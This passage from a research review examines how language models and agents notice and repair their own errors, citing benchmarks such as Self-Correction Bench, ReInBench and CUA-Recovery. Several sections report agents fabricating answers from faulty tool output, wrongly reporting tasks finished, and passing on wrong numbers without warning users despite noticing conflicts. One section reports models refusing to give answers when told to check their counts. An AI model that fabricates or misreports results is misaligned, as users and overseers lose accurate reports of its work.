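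These figures understate how often the models recovered, because many first answers were already right and left nothing to fix. If a model gets 80% of its first answers right and reflection adds three points, it has fixed at least 15% of its wrong answers. The method also misses mistakes that a model corrects before its first candidate answer. Those mistakes are more like an agent's mistakes in the middle of a task than wrong final answers are.

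Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on reasoning cut off after the first, second or a later candidate answer, up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training on other models' reflections mainly taught these models to solve problems and hardly improved their ability to fix their own mistakes.

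d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach at any point in the working. They found them in 6.3% of more than a million responses, mostly from small models. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses with a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% of the others.

That comparison exaggerates the harm. About 83% of this model's changes of course came in sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved whether or not it changed course. In maths, the gap was 18 points, and it shrank to 8 after controlling for the problem being solved. Models apparently change course more often on problems they find hard.

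The study also tests the full DeepSeek-R1 model, but the result is hard to interpret. When it did not change course, the model got only 54% of the maths problems right, whereas the *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports 97.3% on the same set. The test may have cut the model's reasoning short or marked correct answers as wrong.

When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider its maths answers, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, it corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 90% accuracy would fall to about 72%. A prompt to reconsider can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, even if both are equally bad at judging their answers.

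Models may also correct some mistakes without showing it in their visible text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's working and let the model continue. They tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. On school maths problems, the DeepSeek models reached a wrong result in their working but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly more often, in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of a harder set.

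The hidden corrections persisted on newly written problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. They also persisted when the researchers hid the question, which would have stopped a model from solving the problem afresh. Duan and colleagues' agents similarly recovered from some errors without showing any sign of having recognised them.

The same four models seldom recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that the models reached a right answer after wrong working in at most 1.9% of all problems. As a share of the problems with wrong working, this is 0% to 11%. The contrast with the inserted mistakes arises partly because the researchers put those into all the problems, including many that the models could easily solve, while natural mistakes occur mostly in problems that a model finds hard.

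*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) provides evidence of invisible reasoning in larger and newer models too. Adding filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, to the input of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The extra tokens evidently allowed the model to do more useful computation, but the experiment doesn't show that any of this computation involved checking for mistakes.

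### Self-Correction Bench

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it is unable to recognise the mistake, or because it fails to recognise one that it could. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question. Tsui writes the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues as if it had written it.

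In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but when the 3 was in its own reply, it stopped there without correcting it.

Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − *A*(own) / *A*(user),

where *A*(own) is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in its own reply, and *A*(user) is the share when the error is in the user's message. If *A*(user) is zero, the blind spot counts as zero. A model that scores 36.3% with the error in its own reply and 55.6% with the error in the user's message has a blind spot of 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. A negative value means that the model does better with errors in its own reply.

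The benchmark has three sets of problems. The first contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. The second contains 1,313 school maths problems with solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes. The third contains 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models actually made.

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode turned off. It was 62.8% on a separate test of logic and object tracking. With most closed models, a researcher cannot write the beginning of the reply, but Tsui was able to test two from Anthropic. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, and 52.5% for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

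Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, without any training, reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower it from 64.5% to about 7%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy when its own reply contained errors rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

Every answer in the benchmark contains a mistake, so there are no right answers that a word prompting revision could make wrong. The 89.3% figure therefore can't be used to estimate *f*. In ordinary use, most steps are correct, and a model that wrote "Wait" after each of them might do more harm than good, as the right answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B changed to wrong ones suggest.

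A model can also have a small blind spot and still fail to correct most mistakes, because the formula compares two success rates. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had a blind spot of 0.5% on the third set, but it reached the right answer less than half the time in both versions of the test.

Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they were able to catch at least that share. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or they may have had it and failed to use it both in their own output and in the user's message.

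### Explanations of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Model developers often fine-tune on polished answers, which rarely show someone making a mistake and correcting it. In five common datasets of this kind, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm"). In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

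To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets. This reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, but the model improved on maths problems, so it must have learned a general habit of checking. This partly supports the idea that recovery carries over between domains, though only for written problems.

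Whether an error appears in a user's message or in the model's own reply also affects whether the model corrects it. In two small models, Tsui measured the average difference in activations, the numbers a model computes internally, between these two cases. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more errors in their own replies. Random shifts of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly by another mechanism.

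*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation based on how errors spread through the model. As a model produces text, it updates a list of numbers called its hidden state, partly through attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier tokens. The matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in the hidden state at one step affects the next. The product of these matrices over *T* steps, *F*, describes how an early error affects a much later state.

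The spectral radius of *F*, written *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When *F* is applied repeatedly, an error eventually dies away if *ρ* is below 1 but can grow if *ρ* is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has the blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1, because the error then persists and makes the wrong continuation seem likely. They report that *ρ* was 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, which had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two reasoning models, *ρ* was 0.81 and 0.74, and the blind spots were 9.8% and 7.4%.

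The theory contradicts itself about "Wait". Under the theory, a word triggers correction if its effect on the hidden state, *κ*, exceeds (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*). For every model that is supposed to have the blind spot, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word with an effect should work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is then meaningless and conclude that such a model first needs reinforcement learning, yet "Wait" worked in Tsui's experiments without any training. To reproduce that result, they use a *ρ* of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

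The theory also depends on a difference between errors a model generates and errors it reads, but in Tsui's main experiment the researcher supplied the error in both versions, so the model did not generate the error in either. The training-data explanation has better support, because changing the data changed the blind spot.

### An absent skill or an inactive one

If models lack the knowledge to correct their mistakes, self-correction should improve as they learn more. If they have the knowledge but don't use it, a small change in training or prompting could produce a sudden improvement, which would be worse for anyone who relies on gradual progress as a warning.

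Models without reasoning training had at least some ability to correct mistakes that they weren't using. They corrected a mistake in a user's message but ignored the same mistake in their own text. Adding one word, or training on a few thousand examples, removed most of the difference. But these methods only make a model as good at correcting its own text as it already is at correcting a user's message, so they don't help with mistakes it misses in both.

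Much of this improvement has probably already happened. Tsui found that the reasoning models of 2025 had a small or negative blind spot, and leading developers now routinely train models to reason. A future jump from the same cause would have to come from whatever skill these models have but still don't use.

Phan and colleagues provide some evidence that even reasoning models do not fully use their ability to check for mistakes, although the study covers only small models. They compared a model's activations when it silently corrected an inserted mistake with its activations when there was nothing to correct. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it better at finding mistakes, without further training.

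On the benchmark's third set, which contains real mistakes made by language models, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 65.6% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 62.5% when it was in the user's message. The model showed no blind spot for its own errors, but it still failed on about a third of the problems. More knowledge, more time to reason or outside feedback might help with those problems, but checking its own text more often probably would not.

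There is less evidence about the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most capable closed model for which Tsui reports a blind spot, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' test suggests that newer models are harder to mislead. However, Cheng and colleagues told the model to check the incorrect solutions, whereas an agent in the middle of a task often has to decide for itself that something needs checking.

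## Whether agents notice that a step has failed

An agent has more information than a model checking its own reasoning, because its tools return results. Those results help it detect an error mainly when the failed step produces an error message.

### Loud and quiet faults in tools

Kraishan's experiment compares the two cases most directly. It consisted of 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel booking service and a share-trading account. A separate language model, which was not told whether a trial contained a fault, read what the agent wrote after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

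Agents detected 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of quiet ones. This gap did not depend on the kind of loud failure, since detection rates for all three kinds were within a percentage point of each other, even though they call for different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to find another route if a tool is missing and rewrite its call if a parameter has a new name. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, because timeouts and false values typically occurred at the same step.

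Correcting for the 26.8% false-alarm rate lowers these figures. If agents raise false alarms equally often whether or not a value is wrong, they really detected about 44% of the false values, or (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268). The same correction gives 88% for loud failures.

The detection rate *d* therefore depends on the task as well as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right and repairs every error it detects. With the corrected rates, it would finish 61% of 30-step tasks if nine-tenths of its errors were loud, but only 20% if nine-tenths were quiet.

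The experiment is a weaker test of recovery. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a separate run without a fault, but even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. After a false value, runs matched 60.4% of the time. The rate barely fell because a false value that an agent only reads can make its report to the user wrong without changing any file or booking. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%.

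Agents with similar task completion rates can also differ widely in how well they understand what went wrong. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models partly completed tasks that contained an error. When the error was recent, GPT-4o mini completed 89% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 93%, but their diagnosis scores were 46 and 82 out of 100.

### Why an error message is easier to notice

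An agent only has to read an error message to learn that a step has failed. To notice a false value, it needs some idea of what the value should be and has to check the result against it. Kraishan gives the examples of a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a list that has lost an item since the agent last saw it. The information needed to spot these errors is in earlier results, but nothing prompts the agent to look for it.

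Incomplete data can be especially misleading. In one run in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the experimenters varied only what the faulty tool returned, agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% of runs where the tool returned a message that the data were unavailable.

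*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that are visible only in context. In one example, a tool lists "blockchain" as an interest of someone who watches local football videos, because one video mentioned digital fan tokens. Blockchain is a valid interest, so an agent can recognise the mistake only by considering what the person watches.

In one study, ten models continued recorded runs of e-commerce tasks from 167 points, given the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure at each point. Depending on the model, agents identified the problem and took some action in 21% to 34% of runs with a wrong value and 47% to 59% of runs with an explicit failure. Wrong values roughly halved the agents' success rates. Agents noticed 34% of the numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of the categories that had become too broad or too narrow.

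Some wrong results look normal to the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases and found that 11 silently returned a wrong or incomplete result for at least one plausible query mistake. Suppose a catalogue contains 100 samples from women, 30 of them over 60, and ignores a misspelt age condition. If an agent searches for women over 60 but misspells the condition, it gets 100 results instead of 30. A second search, for women who are not over 60, would expose the error if it had the same misspelling, because it would also return 100, and the two groups cannot add up to more than 100.

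An agent has to make extra queries to discover such a contradiction. In a test with artificial faults, agents with no safeguard gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulty runs. Advice from a second language model that received only the original results reduced this to 71.7%. When the second model also received the results of the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. But agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the flagged runs, so better detection alone helped little.

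Agents may also trust a result more because it came from their own tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of a program that did arithmetic for the agent. Six models used the wrong number in 40.2% of cases when it came from their own tool call, but in 1.8% when a user supplied it. This resembles the blind spot for errors in a model's own text. However, the two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to the tool, which may explain some of the gap.

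### Evidence that agents did not use

Agents often fail to use earlier results that contradict a mistake. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in their 95 failed runs, mostly attempts at research questions. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared much later.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those 68 runs no agent acted on it. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 32 runs the evidence was already available when an agent made the error, so the agents could have used it to avoid the mistake.

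The agent that renamed its own account and then waited 81 turns for a reply also had such evidence, though its run is not one of the 95. Two of the results it received contradicted its belief that it had asked the right colleague. This quiet failure was also hard to recognize, because an agent waiting for an answer gets no reply whether the colleague is slow or never received the question.

A sample of failed runs exaggerates how often agents ignore contrary evidence, because it leaves out the runs that agents saved by acting on it. Suppose 100 runs contain such evidence. Agents act on it in 80 runs and save 75 of them, and they ignore it in the other 20, which all fail. Agents then ignored the evidence in 80% of the 25 failed runs, but in only 20% of all runs.

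The language model's annotations have weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well these annotations matched a person's under the same protocol, and a reader who knows that the run failed can spot contrary evidence more easily. In 59% of the runs where a person had earlier labeled the step at which the error began, the model chose a step within one of that label. Also, in 16 runs a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software supplied a final answer that no agent had produced.

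### Whether reasoning helps agents notice

Kraishan paired three reasoning models with models from the same families that answer without long reasoning. For each pair, the table shows the reasoning model's rates minus the other model's rates in trials with a fault, in percentage points.

| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
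| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The differences in recovery are small enough to be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps agents think of another approach more than it helps them check a result. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because much of the difference comes from Qwen3, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never ran.

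In other experiments, however, agents that reasoned were less likely to fabricate answers or accept wrong results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that agents fabricated answers in 25.6% of faulty runs when they had to act without writing out their reasoning, up from 17.3%, though they recovered just as often. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models accepted fewer wrong results than the ordinary versions. For the larger model, the acceptance rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% in web searches and from 37.9% to 19.2% in arithmetic.

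Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Kraishan counts an agent as not noticing a problem if it says nothing about it, but reasoning models can recognise a problem without reporting it. When the two Qwen3 reasoning models in Yang and colleagues' study gave a wrong number from the arithmetic tool as their answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other. It had often included the correct number. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a wrong search result or number included a warning to the user.

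Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three open models. The classifiers could tell correct tool outputs from altered ones almost perfectly, so the activations contained information that the models often failed to use. But a classifier trained on labelled examples may detect a difference that the model cannot readily use. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with altered outputs generally made the models accept fewer wrong numbers, but the strongest shift also made them less accurate when the numbers were correct.

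Instructing one pair of models to check for errors did not bring out an unused ability to detect them. Kraishan told the models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of quiet failures with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

More specific instructions have had some effect. Yang and colleagues told models to investigate conflicting results with further tool calls. This reduced the models' use of wrong numbers from 40.2% to 30.4% without making them less accurate when the tool worked. Zhang and colleagues required three models to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors, but success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise.

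### Tests of newer models

Kraishan tested small or older models, and most of the runs in Wang and colleagues' sample come from earlier agent systems. But stronger models still miss many quiet failures. In Dip and colleagues' test, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs without a safeguard. Yang and colleagues gave altered search results to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models repeated the false answer about half the time. On questions they could answer correctly without searching, they repeated it 33% to 40% of the time.

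*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built a software feature and then extended it in up to nine further stages. Hidden tests checked the code after every stage, but the agents did not see the results. In stages that followed a failed one, agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases, and the rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both about 95%. When agents noticed an earlier error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases, so detection was the bigger obstacle.

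The 94.9% covers only errors that had already escaped the agent's checks once, which are probably the hardest to notice. It leaves out errors that an agent caught and fixed before the end of a stage, because those did not cause the stage to fail. These agents may therefore detect more than 5% of all their errors.

The agents' own tests were of little help to them. Their code passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, and in 45.2% of those that ended with it failing. Agents usually dismissed these failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, they attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older problem. In only 23 of those had they run the test on the earlier code to check.

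### False alarms

An agent that questioned every result would detect every failure, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The 26.8% false-alarm rate in Kraishan's experiment is high for a long task. Suppose an agent makes three quiet errors in 30 steps. At Kraishan's rates, it would raise about seven false alarms and detect fewer than two of the errors. If it made errors at only 1% of steps, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

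The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, told coding agents at random that correct work had failed and asked them to repair it. About 98% of these needless repairs left the code working. If an agent raised false alarms at 26.8% of its correct steps and spoiled 2% of those, it would spoil about 0.5% of its correct steps. In the earlier example of reviewing every step, that is far below the 5.6% limit for an agent that gets 90% of its steps right, but about equal to the limit for one that gets 99% right.

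False alarms do more harm when an agent responds by withholding its answer. When Dip and colleagues told the GPT-5.6 models to check the consistency of every count themselves, wrong answers in faulty runs fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but correct answers in fault-free runs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to give a number.

An agent can be more suspicious without being better at telling correct work from incorrect work. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models, again including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to review finished code. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model scored above 0.15 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. The score is the share of wrong code rejected plus the share of correct code accepted, minus 1.

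A language model that supervises an agent can have the same problem. An early supervisor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. False alarms were much rarer in *When Tools Lie* (2026), though it tested agents on only 31 mathematical problems. Agents required to reflect on their tools' results distrusted a correct one in a single case (3.2%), and agents that could choose whether to check never made this mistake.

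## Whether agents repair the errors they notice

An agent that notices an error still has to find its cause and undo its effects, and agents differ widely in how well they do this. The coding agents in *FeatureArc* repaired most of the earlier errors they noticed. Wang and colleagues studied failed runs by teams of agents. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of these runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out any that a repair saved.

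Two studies from October 2026 measured how well agents that operate a computer recover from errors. In one, agents recovered from about half of their errors. In the other, they rarely completed a task after an error, even when they had noticed it. These results are compatible because the studies looked at different errors.

### Errors in ordinary runs

Duan and colleagues' ReInBench dataset contains 1,403 naturally occurring errors from 1,259 runs. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one.

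Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, and from 32.8% in web tasks. The web runs came from a different agent, built on GPT-5, and included no screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence to confirm a recovery. For both reasons, the gap does not establish that web errors are harder to repair.

The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. The time from recognition to repair varied more, and the longest recoveries took 78 steps in desktop tasks and 48 in web tasks.

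On the shared desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Across all the desktop tasks, Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 errors per run and left 0.35 unrepaired, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1.9 and left 1.05 unrepaired. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made as few errors as Sonnet 4.5 but recovered no better than it did, it would have left 0.55 per run unrepaired. If it had recovered as well as Sonnet 4.5 but made just as many errors, it would have left 0.66. Better recovery therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the drop in unrepaired errors.

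After repairing one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type (200 pairs of errors) and 47.5% of later errors of a different type (413 pairs). An agent that types into the wrong box twice, for example, makes two errors of the same type. When agents repaired both errors in a pair, the second repair took no longer than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

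The 47.5% is slightly below the overall recovery rate of 52%, so there is no sign that repairing one error helped with errors of other types. Even the result for errors of the same type may not reflect learning. An agent that keeps making the same easily fixed mistake will produce many pairs with two successful repairs, even though it has not learned to avoid the mistake.

Some errors are predictably harder to repair than others. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict whether an agent would recover from an error, based on the five steps up to and including it. The system was right for 74% to 77% of errors, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 67% if it had always predicted recovery. The chain formula does not capture this variation because it uses a single value for *dr*, the share of errors an agent recovers from.

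### Errors that had already ruined a run

In the second study, *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents another chance at tasks they had failed. The researchers started with MyPCBench, a set of tasks on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including email, shopping and tax software. They joined these tasks into longer ones in which later parts depend on earlier results, and recorded the correct value at every step of each long task.

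Six agents attempted the tasks. In each failed run, the researchers looked for the decisive mistake, which was the first one that the agent made while it could still have completed the task and never undid. They then restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after that mistake. The agent resumed from there with a record of its earlier steps and a limit of 100 more, but was not told that anything was wrong. The 619 failed runs provided 2,250 starting points. The researchers corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each starting point contained only one decisive mistake.

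In one of the failed runs, an agent had to order a trophy for each category of an office award. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. It could have repaired the error by recounting before it placed the order, but afterwards it would have had to discover the mistake and order a tenth trophy.

The table gives each agent's lowest and highest results across the six distances from the mistake. Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The last column gives results on the original, shorter MyPCBench tasks from a fresh start.

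| Agent | Noticed the error | Pass@3 after the error | Pass@3 from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any distance or had a Pass@3 above 25.5%. The Pass@3 figures may be slightly too low because the language model that judged success was strict. In a check on 80 tasks, human judges passed 20, and the model passed only 15 of those 20.

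OpenCUA-72B noticed more of its errors than Kimi-K3, although it completed far fewer ordinary tasks. This does not show that it is better at detection, because each agent faced only its own failures. A stronger agent probably repairs its obvious errors before they ruin a run, so the errors left for the test would be harder to notice.

### Noticing an error and still failing

A language model judged whether each agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work, based on the first three pieces of reasoning the agent wrote after resuming. Averaged across the six agents, runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it did not. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. Opus 4.8 noticed the most errors, 44.0%, when it resumed five steps after the mistake, but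 it completed none of its tasks from that point.

The 15.6% and 12.2% are success rates for single runs, measured by a different standard of success from Pass@3. One agent succeeded in more than 30% of its single runs, which would be impossible under the Pass@3 standard because no agent's Pass@3 was above 25.5%.

If these rates reflect the true effect of noticing, better detection alone would help very little. An agent that notices 20% of such errors would succeed in 12.9% of its runs, and one that notices all of them would succeed in 15.6%.

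The true effect of noticing an error could be larger, because an agent may notice the error after its first three pieces of reasoning, or repair it without comment. Such runs count as unaware and raise that group's success rate. But agents may mostly notice obvious errors, which may also be easier to repair. In that case, noticing the errors in the other runs would improve success by less than the measured difference between the groups.

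Repair also depends on ordinary skills, such as clicking in the right place. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on shorter desktop tasks, in which agents resumed up to five steps after a decisive mistake. GPT 5.1 noticed 33.9% of the errors, and it completed 23.4% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake. When paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates items on a screen, it noticed almost the same share of errors, 34.6%, but completed 55.8% of the tasks. More accurate clicking presumably helped with both the repair and the rest of the task. Recovery can therefore improve a good deal with almost no change in how well an agent recognises errors.

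### Why later errors are easier to see and harder to trace

As an agent builds on a mistake, the consequences spread to more files, messages and orders, which gives the agent more chances to notice that something is wrong. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues studied, the error became explicit a median of 17 steps after the mistake. In 60.0% of the runs where it became explicit, it did so only at the last step.

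By then the cause may be hard to find. The agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so an agent that resumed 25 steps after a mistake could no longer see the screen where the mistake happened. It had to work backwards from the consequences, then find and correct everything that depended on the mistake. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, but this became evident only at step 43, when it wrongly reported that it had finished.

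Hu and colleagues use this to explain a pattern in their results. From 20 to 25 steps after the mistake, the share of errors that GPT 5.5 noticed rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its Pass@3 fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. For Opus 4.8, the share noticed rose from 18.8% to 27.3%, while Pass@3 fell from 7.7% to zero.

The explanation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. GPT 5.5 had only 69 of the 2,250 starting points, or about 12 at each distance, so a fall of 6.6 points is less than one case. Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B became less likely to notice errors over the same interval. The cases also change with distance, because the researchers left out any starting point that came after the error had become explicit. This reduced the number of starting points from 602 immediately after the mistake to 231 at 25 steps, and the remaining ones involve only errors that took a long time to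 become explicit.

There is better evidence that mistakes get harder to repair as an agent takes more steps after them. In Bu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 33.5% when it did so five steps later. Other agents' success rates fell too. Bu and colleagues suggest that the computer's state drifts further from the goal and that the record of mistaken steps misleads the agent. The second explanation fits the finding in *Contextual Drag* that wrong solutions in a model's context make its new answers worse.

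### Why the two studies give such different results

ReInBench counts all errors the researchers found, including trivial ones and those in successful runs, whereas CUA-Recovery includes only errors that an agent had already failed to repair and that had ruined a run.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, each of which would ruin its task, and repairs 50 of them. Researchers then give it a second chance at the other 50, and it repairs five. The same agent would have a recovery rate of 50% in a study of all the errors and 10% in a study of the second chances.

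The studies also define success differently. ReInBench counts an agent as having recovered if it removes the error, even if it later fails the task. CUA-Recovery requires the agent to repair the error and then finish the rest of the task. Runs in CUA-Recovery averaged about 60 steps.

Bu and colleagues' results fall between the two. The errors in their test also came from failed runs, but the tasks were shorter, and the failures came from 12 different agents. The errors an agent faced therefore included some that other agents had missed.

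ReInBench provides a rough value of the chain formula's *dr* for ordinary errors. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right would finish 25% of 30-step tasks at the desktop rate of 54.8%, and 12% at the web rate of 32.8%. Like the earlier estimate from the whole dataset, these figures are rough because some of the errors would not have ruined the task.

The dataset does not give separate values for *d* and *r*. Agents visibly recognised and repaired 553 errors, or 39% of all errors, so *d* was at least 0.39. Calculating *r* would also require the number of errors that agents noticed but did not repair.

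CUA-Recovery provides values only for errors that agents had not already repaired. For these, *d* was between 0.08 and 0.44, depending on the agent and the distance from the mistake. The 15.6% success rate after noticing an error understates *r* because some agents may have repaired the error and then failed for another reason. If agents completed half of their tasks after a repair, *r* would be about 0.31.

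These stubborn errors matter most for further progress. In the earlier example of a 30-step task, most of the gain came from raising *dr* from 0.5 to 0.9. For that, an agent that repairs 50 of every 100 errors would have to repair 40 of the 50 it currently leaves. A high recovery rate on ordinary errors is therefore a poor guide to how soon agents will complete much longer tasks.

### Whether recovery causes success

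In ReInBench, agents succeeded in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired only some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. These figures alone don't show that complete recovery triples the chance of success or that partial recovery is useless.

But the three groups contain different kinds of runs. An agent that repairs each error with a probability of one half will repair every error in 50% of runs with one error, but in only 6% of runs with four. The partial group contains only runs with at least two errors, which probably involve harder tasks. An easy task may make both full repair and success more likely, even if the repairs make no difference to success.

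Researchers can test whether a recovery step helps by continuing the same run twice, once with the step and once without. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using Qwen3-14B on household tasks described in text. They gave the agent an outdated description of its surroundings, and in one of the two continuations, the software running the agent made it look again. Of 106 tasks, 17 succeeded only when the agent looked again, and 10 succeeded only when it didn't. The net gain from looking again was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 16.0, so the gain may be due to chance. When the original description was correct, two tasks succeeded only when the agent looked again, and six only when it didn't.

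Someone who saw only the runs in which the agent looked again would count every success as a recovery, even if the task would have succeeded anyway. They would also miss the tasks that the second look caused to fail.

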